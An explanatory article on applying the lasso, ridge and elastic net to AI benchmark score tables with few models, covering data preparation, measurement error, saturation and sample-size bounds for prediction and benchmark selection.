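# Lasso and other sparse methods for AI evaluation with many benchmarks and few models

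## Background: score tables with more benchmarks than models

The lasso is a form of linear regression that predicts one quantity from many candidate predictors and can set most of their coefficients to exactly zero. Statisticians use it, and the related methods ridge regression and the elastic net, when they have many predictors and few cases. AI evaluations often produce such data, with benchmarks as the predictors and models as the cases. Developers now report scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and so on) when they release a language model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 benchmark rows in the Kimi K2.5 release. But an analyst who requires the same test conditions for every model, and a score on every benchmark, may have only a dozen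 or so models to compare.

Such results fit into a score matrix, a table with one row per model (an AI system under evaluation, as opposed to a statistical model) and one column per benchmark. Public score matrices are bigger than this and mostly empty, but have the same layout. One column is the target, the score that somebody wants to predict or explain, typically because it is expensive to measure or bears on safety. The other columns are candidate predictors. Here n is the number of models, p is the number of candidate benchmarks, and k is the number of candidates that truly matter to the target. If k is small, say 3 out of 40, a developer could use a method that discards the other 37 to learn which tests to watch. The assumption that k is small is called sparsity, and the lasso's appeal depends on it.

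### Why least squares breaks down

Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, chooses an intercept and one coefficient per benchmark to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual target scores. With only two models and three benchmarks, this problem has no unique solution.

| | Maths | Coding | Retrieval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

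The rules "maths minus 30", "half of coding", "twice retrieval, minus 120" and "three times maths, minus coding, minus 90" all give both target scores exactly. In the last rule, a higher coding score lowers the prediction. All four have zero squared error, so least squares gives no reason to prefer one over another. But they can make different predictions for a new model. If model C scores 70 on maths, 50 on coding and 85 on retrieval, the four rules predict target scores of 40, 25, 50 and 70.

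The perfect fit is also worthless as evidence. If the two target scores were swapped, so that A got 30 and B got 20, "80 minus maths" would fit perfectly. A similar formula could fit any other pair of target scores, even random ones.

A linear regression on p benchmarks has p + 1 unknowns (an intercept and p coefficients), and n models give n equations. Once p reaches n, there are more unknowns than equations, so any exact solution is one of infinitely many. An exact solution exists barring coincidences, such as two models with identical benchmark scores but different target scores. Even n − 1 benchmarks are generally enough to fit any target perfectly. With 15 models and 40 benchmarks, 26 of the 41 unknowns can in general take any value, and the other 15 can be chosen to keep the error at zero.

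### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Penalised regression breaks the tie by charging for large coefficients. Ridge regression came first. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, had in mind data from physics, chemistry and engineering in which the predictors were correlated and the least-squares coefficients came out far too large to make sense. In a common modern scaling, ridge minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σⱼ βⱼ²

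where yᵢ is the target score of model i, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it, and βⱼ is the coefficient of benchmark j. The number λ (lambda) is the penalty level. At zero the formula is ordinary least squares. As λ rises, the coefficients as a group shrink towards zero, but ridge keeps every benchmark in the regression. For any λ above zero there is exactly one solution, however many benchmarks there are.

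Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted ridge's stability together with a shorter list of predictors, and got both by charging for absolute values in place of squares:

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first real data set in that paper had eight clinical measurements of prostate cancer patients, and the lasso kept three of them. With benchmark scores, the lasso likewise selects the benchmarks that have non-zero coefficients.

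The situation that looks most like a score matrix, with far more predictors than cases, came from genomics. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, worked with 7,129 genes measured in 72 leukaemia samples, only 38 of them available for fitting. The lasso can select at most n predictors, so at most 38 genes. From a group of genes that rise and fall together it also tends to keep one, more or less arbitrarily. Their remedy mixes the two penalties. In the form given in *Model selection for inferential models with high dimensional data*, the elastic net minimises

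(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ [ ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ| ]

with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the lasso and setting it to 0 gives ridge. Anything in between can still produce zeros, but strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave together. On the leukaemia data the elastic net kept 45 genes and classified all 34 remaining samples correctly.

Before fitting any of these methods, an analyst standardises each benchmark by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty would depend on the benchmark's units. A benchmark scored from 0 to 1 needs a much larger coefficient than a rating in the thousands to have the same effect, so its penalty would be much larger.

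The effect of the penalties is easiest to see when the standardised benchmarks are also uncorrelated. The squared-error term then splits into a constant plus a separate piece for each benchmark, ½(β − b)², where b is the least-squares coefficient. For the lasso, each coefficient minimises ½(β − b)² + λ|β|. If b = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the slope of this expression for positive β is β − 0.9 + 0.2, which is zero at β = 0.7. If b = 0.1 instead, moving β up from zero lowers the squared term at a rate of 0.1 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so the coefficient stays at zero. In general, the lasso subtracts λ from the size of each least-squares coefficient, stopping at zero. For ridge, the slope is β − b + λβ, which is zero at β = b/(1 + λ), so a nonzero b shrinks but never reaches zero. The elastic net subtracts λα, stopping at zero, and then divides by 1 + λ(1 − α).

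| Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.2 | Ridge, λ = 0.25 | Elastic net, λ = 0.4, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

A zero in the table's lasso column means that the benchmark's least-squares coefficient was smaller than the penalty level, so the benchmark may still have an effect. The sizes of the nonzero lasso coefficients are also poor guides to relative importance, because the top benchmark's coefficient is seven times the next one's under the lasso but three times under least squares and ridge.

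Values of λ are not comparable across papers. Zou and Hastie leave out the factor 1/(2n) and standardise differently, so their lasso subtracts λ/2. Their final version of the elastic net also scales the coefficients back up to undo some of the shrinkage.

The benchmarks in a real score matrix are never all uncorrelated. With n models, at most n − 1 standardised benchmarks can be exactly uncorrelated with one another, so among forty benchmarks on fifteen models, some must be correlated. The two-model table is the extreme case, because standardisation turns all three of its benchmarks into the same column, −1 for A and +1 for B. Ridge gives the three equal coefficients. The lasso's objective has the same value however one divides a given total among them, so its penalty does not break the tie.

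A penalty picks an answer without adding information. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PACE*. They wanted to use individual questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks to predict scores on expensive agentic benchmarks, where a model works through long tasks with tools. With nearly 60,000 candidate questions and only 14 models, they judged a joint lasso or ridge fit to be severely under-determined and prone to overfitting, so they scored each question separately.

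Analysts usually choose the penalty level by cross-validation. They split the models into groups, fit the regression with one group left out, measure the error on that group, and repeat until every group has been left out once. They do this for each candidate penalty level and choose the one with the lowest average error.

### Three jobs that share a name

People who fit a lasso to benchmark scores often say they want interpretable results, which can mean at least three different things.

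One task is to predict scores that nobody has measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recover hidden scores in a public score matrix with a median error of 4.6 points. Prediction does not require a readable regression, or any coefficients on benchmarks. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) fills the gaps in a table using a network without updating its weights on that table. On two sparse score matrices, this network has lower error than kernel ridge regression, a non-linear relative of ridge.

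Another is short-listing, which means choosing a few benchmarks to run on each new model and inferring its scores on the rest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tests several selection rules on 11 score matrices and finds that careful selection helps most when only a few benchmarks can be run. The same idea works within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) selects 5% of the questions and predicts the full score with ridge or kernel ridge regression, using data from only 15 to 30 models.

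More than one short list of benchmarks can predict a model's other scores well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a list of five that predicts the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points, and a cheaper list of five with an error of 4.55. The lists share only two benchmarks, the science test GPQA-D and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Having a choice of lists is useful for saving money, but it is also a reason not to treat either list as the five abilities that matter. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a benchmark with a predictable score may still be worth running, because the run can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data before.

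The remaining task, explanation, is to say which abilities drive the target, which is a causal claim. If coding ability drives the target, then a model that gets better at coding, with its other abilities unchanged, should get better at the target. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) argues that researchers routinely confuse explanation with prediction. She traces part of the difference to the expected squared error of a prediction, which is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias (from using the wrong regression) and variance (from estimating it on limited data). Explanation requires low bias, but prediction only requires a low total, so a wrong regression can predict better than the correct one.

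With 15 models, a regression can easily predict better if it leaves out a benchmark that truly matters. Suppose that the benchmark has a standardised coefficient of 0.1 and is uncorrelated with the others, and that the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.5. Leaving the benchmark out adds 0.1² = 0.010 to the expected squared error, while estimating its coefficient by least squares adds 0.5²/15, or about 0.017.

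So success at prediction does not establish an explanation, as the lasso's first simulation shows. Tibshirani generated data sets with more observations (20) than predictors (eight), and three of the predictors mattered. The lasso had the lowest error of the methods compared, but it selected exactly the right three predictors only 2.5% of the time. Its selection contained all three in 95.5% of cases, usually with some irrelevant ones.

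AI evaluation papers often move from using a sparse model for prediction to interpreting the predictors it selects. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) fits an elastic net to predict how well a language model will serve as the starting point for a reward model, a system that scores other models' answers. Five predictors get non-zero weights: two coding benchmarks, one safety benchmark, one instruction-following benchmark, and the number of parameters. The paper notes that these match the categories of the target benchmark. There may well be a reason for the match, but cross-validation tested only the predictions, and a different small set of predictors might have predicted the target equally well.

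The PACE results include a starker example. Song and colleagues predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test in which models repair bugs in real software, to within about 2 percentage points on average for models left out of the fitting. The 100 questions they use for these predictions draw heavily on visual puzzles and web-page screenshots. They sensibly explain that most of the 14 models already handle the coding questions, so those questions separate the models poorly, whereas the visual ones separate them well. Visual skill probably doesn't help a model fix text-only bugs. Yet the paper also presents the selected questions as evidence of which skills each target benchmark demands, and low prediction error cannot support that reading.

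### A running example

The later steps use the example of an imaginary evaluation team, with illustrative numbers. The team has scores for 15 models on 40 cheap benchmarks, with none missing. It also has each model's score on one expensive target, an agentic software-engineering test that takes days and thousands of dollars per model. So n is 15, p is 40, and k is unknown. The models come from five developers, and each developer's three models share a base model, so there are five model families of three.

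The team wants to skip the costly test for its sixteenth model, cut the 40 benchmarks to a handful, and tell its training staff which abilities to work on. A single lasso fit will seem to make all three possible.

Model families make even predictive accuracy harder to judge. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses ridge regression to predict the benchmark scores of 996 models from 10,000 features, each measuring the probability a model assigns to a given text. The correlations between predicted and actual scores range from 0.94 to 0.97 across six benchmarks. The paper recommends interpreting them conservatively, because prediction may be easier when the training data includes near-copies of a test model. In the imaginary team's table, each model held out for testing has two siblings in the training data.

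## Preparing the score table and measuring its errors

With only 15 models, the choices an analyst makes before fitting the lasso can determine which benchmarks it selects. Zeng and Papailiopoulos document most of these choices for the matrix they built from release posts, technical reports and leaderboards. Their raw table from May 2026 had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in only 7.6% of its cells.

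### Rows and columns

Many language models can run at several reasoning settings, which differ in how much computation the model uses before it answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer features most prominently. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives each setting its own row and gets 421 rows from a public leaderboard. Zhu calls separate rows the more conservative choice and uses one row per base model as a check. For a lasso, one row per base model is usually safer, because five settings of one model provide much less information than five separate models but still add five to n in every formula. All the scores in a row should also come from the same setting, because a row that mixes settings doesn't describe a system anyone runs.

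The lasso chooses arbitrarily between near-duplicate columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one column per family of tasks and fill its gaps with scores from another version only if that version uses the same scale. After merging rows and columns, they had 181 models and 304 benchmarks. Some closely related columns remained, including several years of the mathematics competition AIME, as did composites such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines other benchmarks. An analyst should drop any composite that includes the target benchmark, because its score is partly calculated from the score being predicted.

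Scores in one column may also come from different test conditions. Where sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the developer's release post first and independent leaderboards last. They warn that scores from developers' own materials may be too favourable. They give the share of such scores as about four in five in one place and about half in another. They also note that a score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs because of randomness in the model's answers, and by more than 5 points with a different harness (the software that prompts the model and grades its answers).

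A harness that adds five points to every model's score is harmless, because subtracting the column's mean removes the shift. If it adds five points to only half the models, it introduces variation unrelated to ability, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept scores measured under mixed conditions because they want only a rough prediction, and requiring uniform conditions would leave too few scores. An analyst who wants to identify which benchmarks matter should be stricter. Zhu's leaderboard, for example, runs every model under a single harness.

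### Putting scores on a common scale

Improving from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while improving from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%. The logit transform, log(s/(100 − s)) for a percentage score s, accounts for this by stretching both ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 units, compared with 0.41 for going from 50% to 60%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos apply the transform to percentage scores but not to ratings such as Elo. They first move scores at the very ends of the scale slightly inwards, because the logit of 0 or 100 is infinite. Of the seven transforms they tried, the logit was among the best for recovering hidden scores, though only by small margins.

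The logit also amplifies noise in scores near the ceiling. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of a logit score is about 0.09 for a model that scores 50% and 0.32 for one that scores 98%. A few models near the ceiling can then dominate the fit, so it is worth checking whether the method selects the same benchmarks without the transform.

The scores should next be standardised using the mean and standard deviation of the training models alone. Zhu computes these on each training split and applies them to the held-out models. This matters a lot when there are few models. Suppose that 12 training models average 60 on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5, and that the three held-out siblings all score 75. Each sibling is then 3 standard deviations above the training mean. If the analyst standardises all 15 models together, the mean rises to 63 and the standard deviation to 7.5,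 so each sibling is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Including the held-out models in the calculation makes them look less unusual than a new model with the same score would.

### Gaps in the table

After merging, the public matrix was more than 92% empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, removing models and benchmarks until all that remained met these minimums. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. They also report what other thresholds would have produced.

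| Minimum per model | Minimum per benchmark | Filled | Models | Benchmarks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw table | Raw table | 7.6% | 188 | 316 | 4,493 |
| 10 | 16 | 28.6% | 112 | 70 | 2,246 |
| 15 | 8 | 23.3% | 84 | 133 | 2,604 |
| 15 | 12 | 36.7% | 61 | 81 | 1,811 |
| 15 | 16 | 47.6% | 53 | 53 | 1,337 |
| 20 | 12 | 47.8% | 41 | 69 | 1,353 |

An ordinary lasso needs a score in every cell, but even the fullest of these tables is less than half full. The largest complete tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could extract from a public record of 188 models had 42 models on 4 benchmarks, 11 models on 7, or 6 models on 13.

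Zhu also uses only complete rows, which cuts the 421 rows to 96 on twelve benchmarks. Requiring one more benchmark, the multimodal test MMMU-Pro, would have left at most 66. Zhu fixed the coverage rule before looking at any scores, which prevents an analyst from choosing rows and columns to get a preferred result. Using only complete rows limits the conclusions to models tested on all the selected benchmarks.

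The alternative is to fill in the missing scores, which are not missing at random. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones. This violates the assumption of uniform sampling behind the standard guarantees for matrix completion. A developer may also leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly, and filling that gap with the benchmark's average would overstate the model's performance. More elaborate methods predict each missing score from the model's other scores. The lasso then treats those predictions as measurements, and the benchmarks look more alike than they are. If the target benchmark is used to fill the gaps, information about it also leaks into the predictors. An analyst who fills a few gaps should leave the target out and redo the filling within each training split.

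Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, change the lasso so that missing scores don't have to be filled in. They estimate the variances and covariances it needs from the available scores, then rescale them to account for the missing ones. Their guarantee assumes that each score goes missing independently of the others and of its own value. The number of models it requires contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)⁴, where ρ is the missing share in the worst column. That factor is 1.5 when 10% of the scores are missing and 16 when half are. At the 77% missing in the filtered public matrix, it would be about 340 if the gaps were spread evenly across columns, and larger otherwise.

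### How much error a score contains

Even a table with no missing scores contains score error, which is the difference between a reported score and the average over endless repetitions under the same conditions. Here, each repetition uses fresh questions of the same kind. If a model's true accuracy is q and the benchmark has m independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(q(1 − q)/m). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points with 30 questions, as in one year's AIME, and 1.8 points with 500.

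An error of 7.3 points matters more when the models' true scores are close together. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between models. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 30-question benchmark has a reliability of 25/(25 + 53.3), or about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variance in that column is noise. With the same spread of true scores, the 500-question benchmark has a reliability of 0.89.

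The figure of 0.32 is somewhat too low, because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every model's score, and standardising removes that shared shift. If any two models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the error that affects comparisons has half the variance, and reliability rises to 0.48. Related questions lower reliability, because ten bugs from one software project may provide only as much information as three or four independent questions.

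Evaluators can measure part of this error by running a benchmark more than once. Loh and Wainwright give the usual estimate of the variance of a single run, which is the sum of the squared differences between each run and its model's mean, divided by the total number of runs minus the number of models. Three runs of one model at 70, 72 and 74 give a variance of 8/2 = 4, so a single run has a standard error of 2 points. Repeated runs do not measure the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. A model that always solves the same 24 of 30 problems scores 80% every time, but it might score 70% on another 30. Repeated runs also don't reveal errors from a harness or an AI judge that stays the same throughout.

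Published tables rarely include the information needed to measure errors in the scores. According to Zhu, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, found that only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Question counts are usually public, though, so the formula can at least give a first estimate of the errors.

### Ceilings and floors

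Reliability also falls when the true scores bunch together. If every model scores between 95% and 97%, a benchmark can have thousands of questions and still do little to show which model is better. The same happens when a test is so hard that every model scores near the bottom. Standardising makes this worse for the lasso because it gives every column the same variance, so the penalty treats a column that is mostly noise the same as one that mostly reflects ability.

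Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 well-known benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and they count 0.7 or more as high. Choosing newer benchmarks helps only a little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the study's saturation rates as 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, a difference that was not statistically significant.

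The headline figure depends on how questions are counted. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in the standard error to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the best model scores 92% on such a benchmark and the fifth best scores 90%, the index is 0.95, which they class as very high saturation. With all 500 questions counted, it is 0.29, which they class as low. When they used the full count instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

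A benchmark that cannot separate the five best models may still separate a wider range of models well, so an analyst should calculate reliability for the specific models in the table.

### What noisy predictors do to the lasso

Error in the target does less harm than error in a predictor. If it is unrelated to the predictors, it adds to the residual, so the analyst needs more models to detect the same effect. Error in a predictor changes the coefficients. For a single benchmark in raw points, it multiplies the least-squares slope by the reliability. After standardising, the multiplier is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.56 for the 30-question test, so a true coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.17. With uncorrelated benchmarks and a penalty level of 0.2, the lasso would keep this benchmark if its scores were exact, but with the error it sets the coefficient to zero.

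When benchmarks are correlated, the lost weight can go to a benchmark that has no effect on the target. Suppose the target depends only on mathematical ability, with a standardised coefficient of 1, and the 30-question test measures this ability. A large knowledge benchmark has no effect on the target, but its true scores correlate at 0.8 with the true mathematics scores, which is close to the average correlation of 0.79 among Zhu's twelve benchmarks. Suppose also that the knowledge benchmark has negligible error and that there are enough models to make sampling error negligible.

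If the mathematics scores were exact, the lasso would never select the knowledge benchmark at any penalty level. With a reliability of 0.32, the mathematics score's correlation with the target drops from 1 to 0.56, while the knowledge score's correlation stays at 0.8. As the penalty level falls, the lasso now selects the knowledge benchmark first. At a penalty level of 0.4, the knowledge benchmark has a coefficient of 0.4 and the mathematics test has zero. Even with no penalty, their coefficients are 0.68 and 0.26. This weighting is sensible for prediction, because the knowledge score predicts the target better, but it is wrong as an explanation, and adding more models would not correct it.

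Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012) prove in *Measurement Error in Lasso* that, in general, lasso converges to the wrong coefficients as the number of cases grows if measurement error is not corrected. To select the right predictors reliably, the uncorrected lasso essentially needs one of two conditions, both unlikely for benchmarks: either the relevant predictors are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones, or the errors have the same pattern of correlations as the true scores.

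They also ran simulations with 100 cases and 500 predictors, five of which mattered. With uncorrelated predictors and a reliability of about 0.71, the ordinary lasso found 3.8 of the five on average, along with 23 irrelevant ones. A version corrected for measurement error found 3.6, along with 12 irrelevant ones, or about three false selections for every true one. Some of these false selections probably weren't caused by measurement error, since a lasso tuned by cross-validation often selects too many predictors even without it.

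### Corrections and what they need

The correction starts from a simple fact about squared error. Noise in the predictors raises the expected squared error by an amount that grows with the squares of their coefficients, so it acts like a hidden ridge penalty that is heaviest on the noisiest benchmarks. Loh and Wainwright subtract it. If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, their corrected lasso minimises

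(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − ½ Σⱼ τⱼ² βⱼ² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where τⱼ² is the error variance of benchmark j, on the same scale as its standardised scores.

When benchmarks outnumber models, some changes to the coefficients leave every prediction the same, as with least squares. The squared error then does not rise to offset the subtracted term, so the formula can fall without limit as the coefficients grow. Loh and Wainwright prevent this by capping the total size of the coefficients, but a suitable cap depends on k and on the true coefficients, which are unknown.

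*CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (Datta and Zou, 2015) describes a method that avoids the cap. After the subtraction, the estimated covariances imply that some combinations of benchmarks have negative variance, which is impossible. CoCoLasso replaces them with the closest set of covariances that could exist, so ordinary lasso software can fit the model. In simulations with 100 cases and 250 predictors, it predicted better than Loh and Wainwright's method in every setting but usually selected more irrelevant predictors. In the hardest case, where reliability was about 0.39 and all predictors had a correlation of 0.5, CoCoLasso typically selected two of the three relevant predictors and 21 irrelevant ones, while Loh and Wainwright's method selected one relevant predictor and five irrelevant ones.

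These methods need the error variances, which evaluators can estimate more easily than most users can, from question counts and repeated runs. The methods still don't fully fit benchmark data. They use one error variance per benchmark, but the variance also depends on the model's score. With 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points for a model scoring 50% and 4.0 points for one scoring 95%. The methods also assume that the errors are unrelated to the residual in the target.

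A shared judge or harness can break that last assumption. If an AI judge favours long answers, a long-winded model will score too high on every benchmark that uses the judge. Sørensen and colleagues show that false selections become more likely when errors are more strongly correlated across benchmarks than the true scores are. A correction can allow for this if the analyst knows the covariances between the errors, but these can't be calculated from question counts. Regrading the same answers with a second judge would give some idea of them. If the target uses the same judge too, the lasso may select a benchmark because its scores share the target's bias, and the standard corrections do not account for that.

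Correction is also unnecessary when the imaginary team only wants to predict the target for a sixteenth model, whose benchmark scores will contain the same kind of error as those of the other 15. The uncorrected regression already gives noisy benchmarks less weight, and ordinary cross-validation measures how well it predicts from noisy scores. The team needs the coefficients on the true scores, however, when it tells its training staff which abilities to work on. Datta and Zou show that ordinary cross-validation is biased when the aim is to recover these coefficients, and they provide a corrected version.

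With 15 models, though, a correction tested on 100 cases is a weak remedy, and it is better to reduce the error before fitting. Sørensen and colleagues did some of this in a genetics example by keeping only the 1,857 of 20,931 genes whose error variance was less than half the observed variance. The equivalent rule for benchmarks is to keep those with a reliability above 0.5. The 30-question mathematics test has a reliability of only 0.32, but merging three years of the same competition into one 90-question column would raise it to 0.58.

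## Checking whether there are enough models

Whether 15 models are enough depends on whether the goal is to predict the target, estimate the coefficients or select the right benchmarks, because lasso theory has separate guarantees for each. All of these guarantees assume that each target score is a weighted sum of error-free benchmark scores plus a residual, and that the residuals are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

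### Predicting the target

In a small table, even a benchmark unrelated to the target will covary slightly with the residuals by chance. For one standardised benchmark, this covariance has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The largest of p such covariances usually stays below σ√(2 log p/n), where log is the natural logarithm. With 15 models and 40 benchmarks, this threshold is 0.70σ, and all 40 covariances stay below it at least 74% of the time. More certainty requires a higher threshold. *On the Prediction Performance of the Lasso* (2014) sets the penalty level just above σ√(2 log(p/δ)/n) for a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so 90% certainty requires a penalty level of about 0.94σ.

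If the penalty level λ is at least as large as every chance covariance, then

(1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ*)² ≤ 4λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ* is the target score of model i without its residual and βⱼ is the true coefficient of benchmark j. The proof is short. The lasso minimises its objective, so its solution does at least as well as the true coefficients. It follows that half the prediction error is at most the gain from fitting noise, plus λ times the true coefficients' absolute sum, minus λ times the estimated coefficients' absolute sum. The gain from fitting noise is at most λ times the two sums together. The estimated coefficients cancel, leaving 2λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

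With λ at the noise threshold, the bound on the lasso's prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which statisticians call the slow rate. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many models. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015) notes that the bound's only condition on the predictors is a limit on their scale, which standardising them meets.

Suppose that only one benchmark matters, with a standardised coefficient of 0.87, and that σ is 0.5. This benchmark is a very strong predictor, explaining 75% of the variance in the target. The bound is 4 × 0.35 × 0.87, or about 1.2. Predicting the average target score for every model would have an error of only 0.75, so the guarantee is useless here. The bound would fall below 0.75 only with at least 40 models. The lasso may still predict well with 15, since the bound covers the worst case, but it would have to be tested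 on held-out models to find out.

### The fast rate and its condition

The fast rate is of order σ²k log p/n, so doubling the number of models halves it. It requires sparsity and the restricted eigenvalue condition, which *Restricted Eigenvalue Conditions on Subgaussian Random Matrices* (2009) describes as one of the weakest conditions that guarantee good results from the lasso.

The condition requires that the lasso's likely errors are not among the coefficient changes that leave every prediction the same. With a large enough penalty, those errors have a known pattern: their absolute sum over the irrelevant benchmarks is, with high probability, at most three times their absolute sum over the k relevant ones. For every set of k benchmarks, and every change d to the coefficients that fits this pattern, consider the ratio

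√((1/n) Σᵢ (change in prediction i)²) / √(Σ dⱼ² over the k benchmarks)

The smallest value of this ratio is κ, which must be above zero for the condition to hold. The best possible value of κ is 1, because changing a single coefficient gives a ratio of exactly 1. If two benchmarks have identical standardised scores, κ is zero, because raising one coefficient by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes no prediction.

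*Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008) shows that the condition also requires every set of 2k columns to be linearly independent. Standardised columns for 15 models have only 14 independent dimensions, so the condition fails once k reaches 8. The paper also gives a simple sufficient test for k = 1: all correlations between benchmarks are below 1/7 in size. No table of 40 benchmarks on 15 models can pass this test, because at least one pair will have a correlation of 0.22 or more in size. The condition might still hold for k below 8, but calculating κ means searching every set of k benchmarks.

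Under this condition, Bickel and colleagues bound all three quantities in the table below. They set λ to Aσ√(log p/n) with A above 2√2, which makes λ more than twice the noise threshold. The last column applies the bounds to the example with 15 models, 40 benchmarks and one true predictor. It uses the best possible κ and A = 4, for which the bounds hold with a probability of at least 97.5%.

| Quantity | Bound | In the example |
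|---|---|---|
| Average squared prediction error | 16A²σ²k log p/(κ²n) | 15.7 |
| Sum of absolute errors in the coefficients | 16Aσk√(log p/n)/κ² | 15.9 |
| Number of benchmarks selected | 64φk/κ² | More than 170 |

Here φ is the largest eigenvalue of the benchmarks' correlation matrix, which is at least 40/15. None of the bounds is informative. The bound on prediction error is above 0.75, the error from predicting the average. The bound on coefficient error is above the true coefficient of 0.87, and the bound on the number of benchmarks selected is above the 40 available. The prediction bound falls below 0.75 only with 315 models.

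The slow rate can give a better guarantee than the fast rate. With the same penalty, the slow-rate bound in this example is 3.4. *Maximum Regularized Likelihood Estimators* (2017) notes more generally that "fast" bounds are not necessarily fast, and mentions a proposal to call them "sparsity bounds" and the slow ones "penalty bounds".

The lasso needs a condition on the benchmarks to predict at the fast rate, even though two near-duplicates predict about equally well. *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso* (2018) proves that the lasso cannot achieve this rate without a closely related condition. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) suggests that the requirement might be an artifact of the proof, but the 2018 result rules that out for the lasso. An exhaustive search over sets of k predictors can achieve the fast rate without any such condition, so the requirement comes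 from using the lasso.

### Selecting the right benchmarks

For selection, there is a formula for the number of models. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studied independent, normally distributed predictors and found that the lasso goes from failure to success at

n = 2k log(p − k) + k + 1

Success means selecting exactly the right predictors, with the right signs. For 40 benchmarks, the formula gives a requirement of 9.3 models if there is one true predictor, 17.6 if there are two and 25.7 if there are three. The team's 15 models are therefore enough for one true predictor but not for two.

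The larger public matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has 84 models and 133 benchmarks. That would be enough to identify seven true predictors if every score were present, but most are missing. Song and colleagues' study of agentic benchmarks has only 14 models. With nearly 60,000 candidate questions, identifying even one true predictor would take about 24.

The formula is asymptotic. Wainwright proves it as k, n − k and p − k all grow without limit, and one predictor out of 40 is far from that limit. In simulations with 128 to 512 predictors, the chance of success rises steeply around the threshold, and more steeply in larger problems, so the rise should be more gradual with 40 benchmarks. Small terms also matter at this size. The abstract of the journal version, *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery* (Wainwright, 2009), gives the threshold as 2k log(p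 − k), without the final k + 1. By that formula, two predictors need 14.6 models, and the team would just have enough.

In a small table, the lasso can still select the wrong predictors even when the number of observations passes the threshold. The first simulation in the original lasso paper had 20 observations, more than the 13.7 the formula requires, but the lasso selected exactly the right predictors only 2.5% of the time. Those predictors were correlated, which can raise the number of observations needed.

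### The smallest effect the lasso can find

Wainwright's result also requires every relevant benchmark's true coefficient to be large enough that the penalty doesn't reduce it to zero. λ has to be around the noise threshold or higher to keep out irrelevant benchmarks, but when benchmarks are uncorrelated, the lasso also subtracts λ from the relevant coefficients. In the team's table, the lasso therefore has only a 50% chance of selecting a benchmark with a true coefficient of 0.70σ. For a 90% chance, the coefficient must be about 1.03σ. If the benchmark is the only one that matters, these coefficients correspond to true correlations with the target of 0.57 and 0.72.

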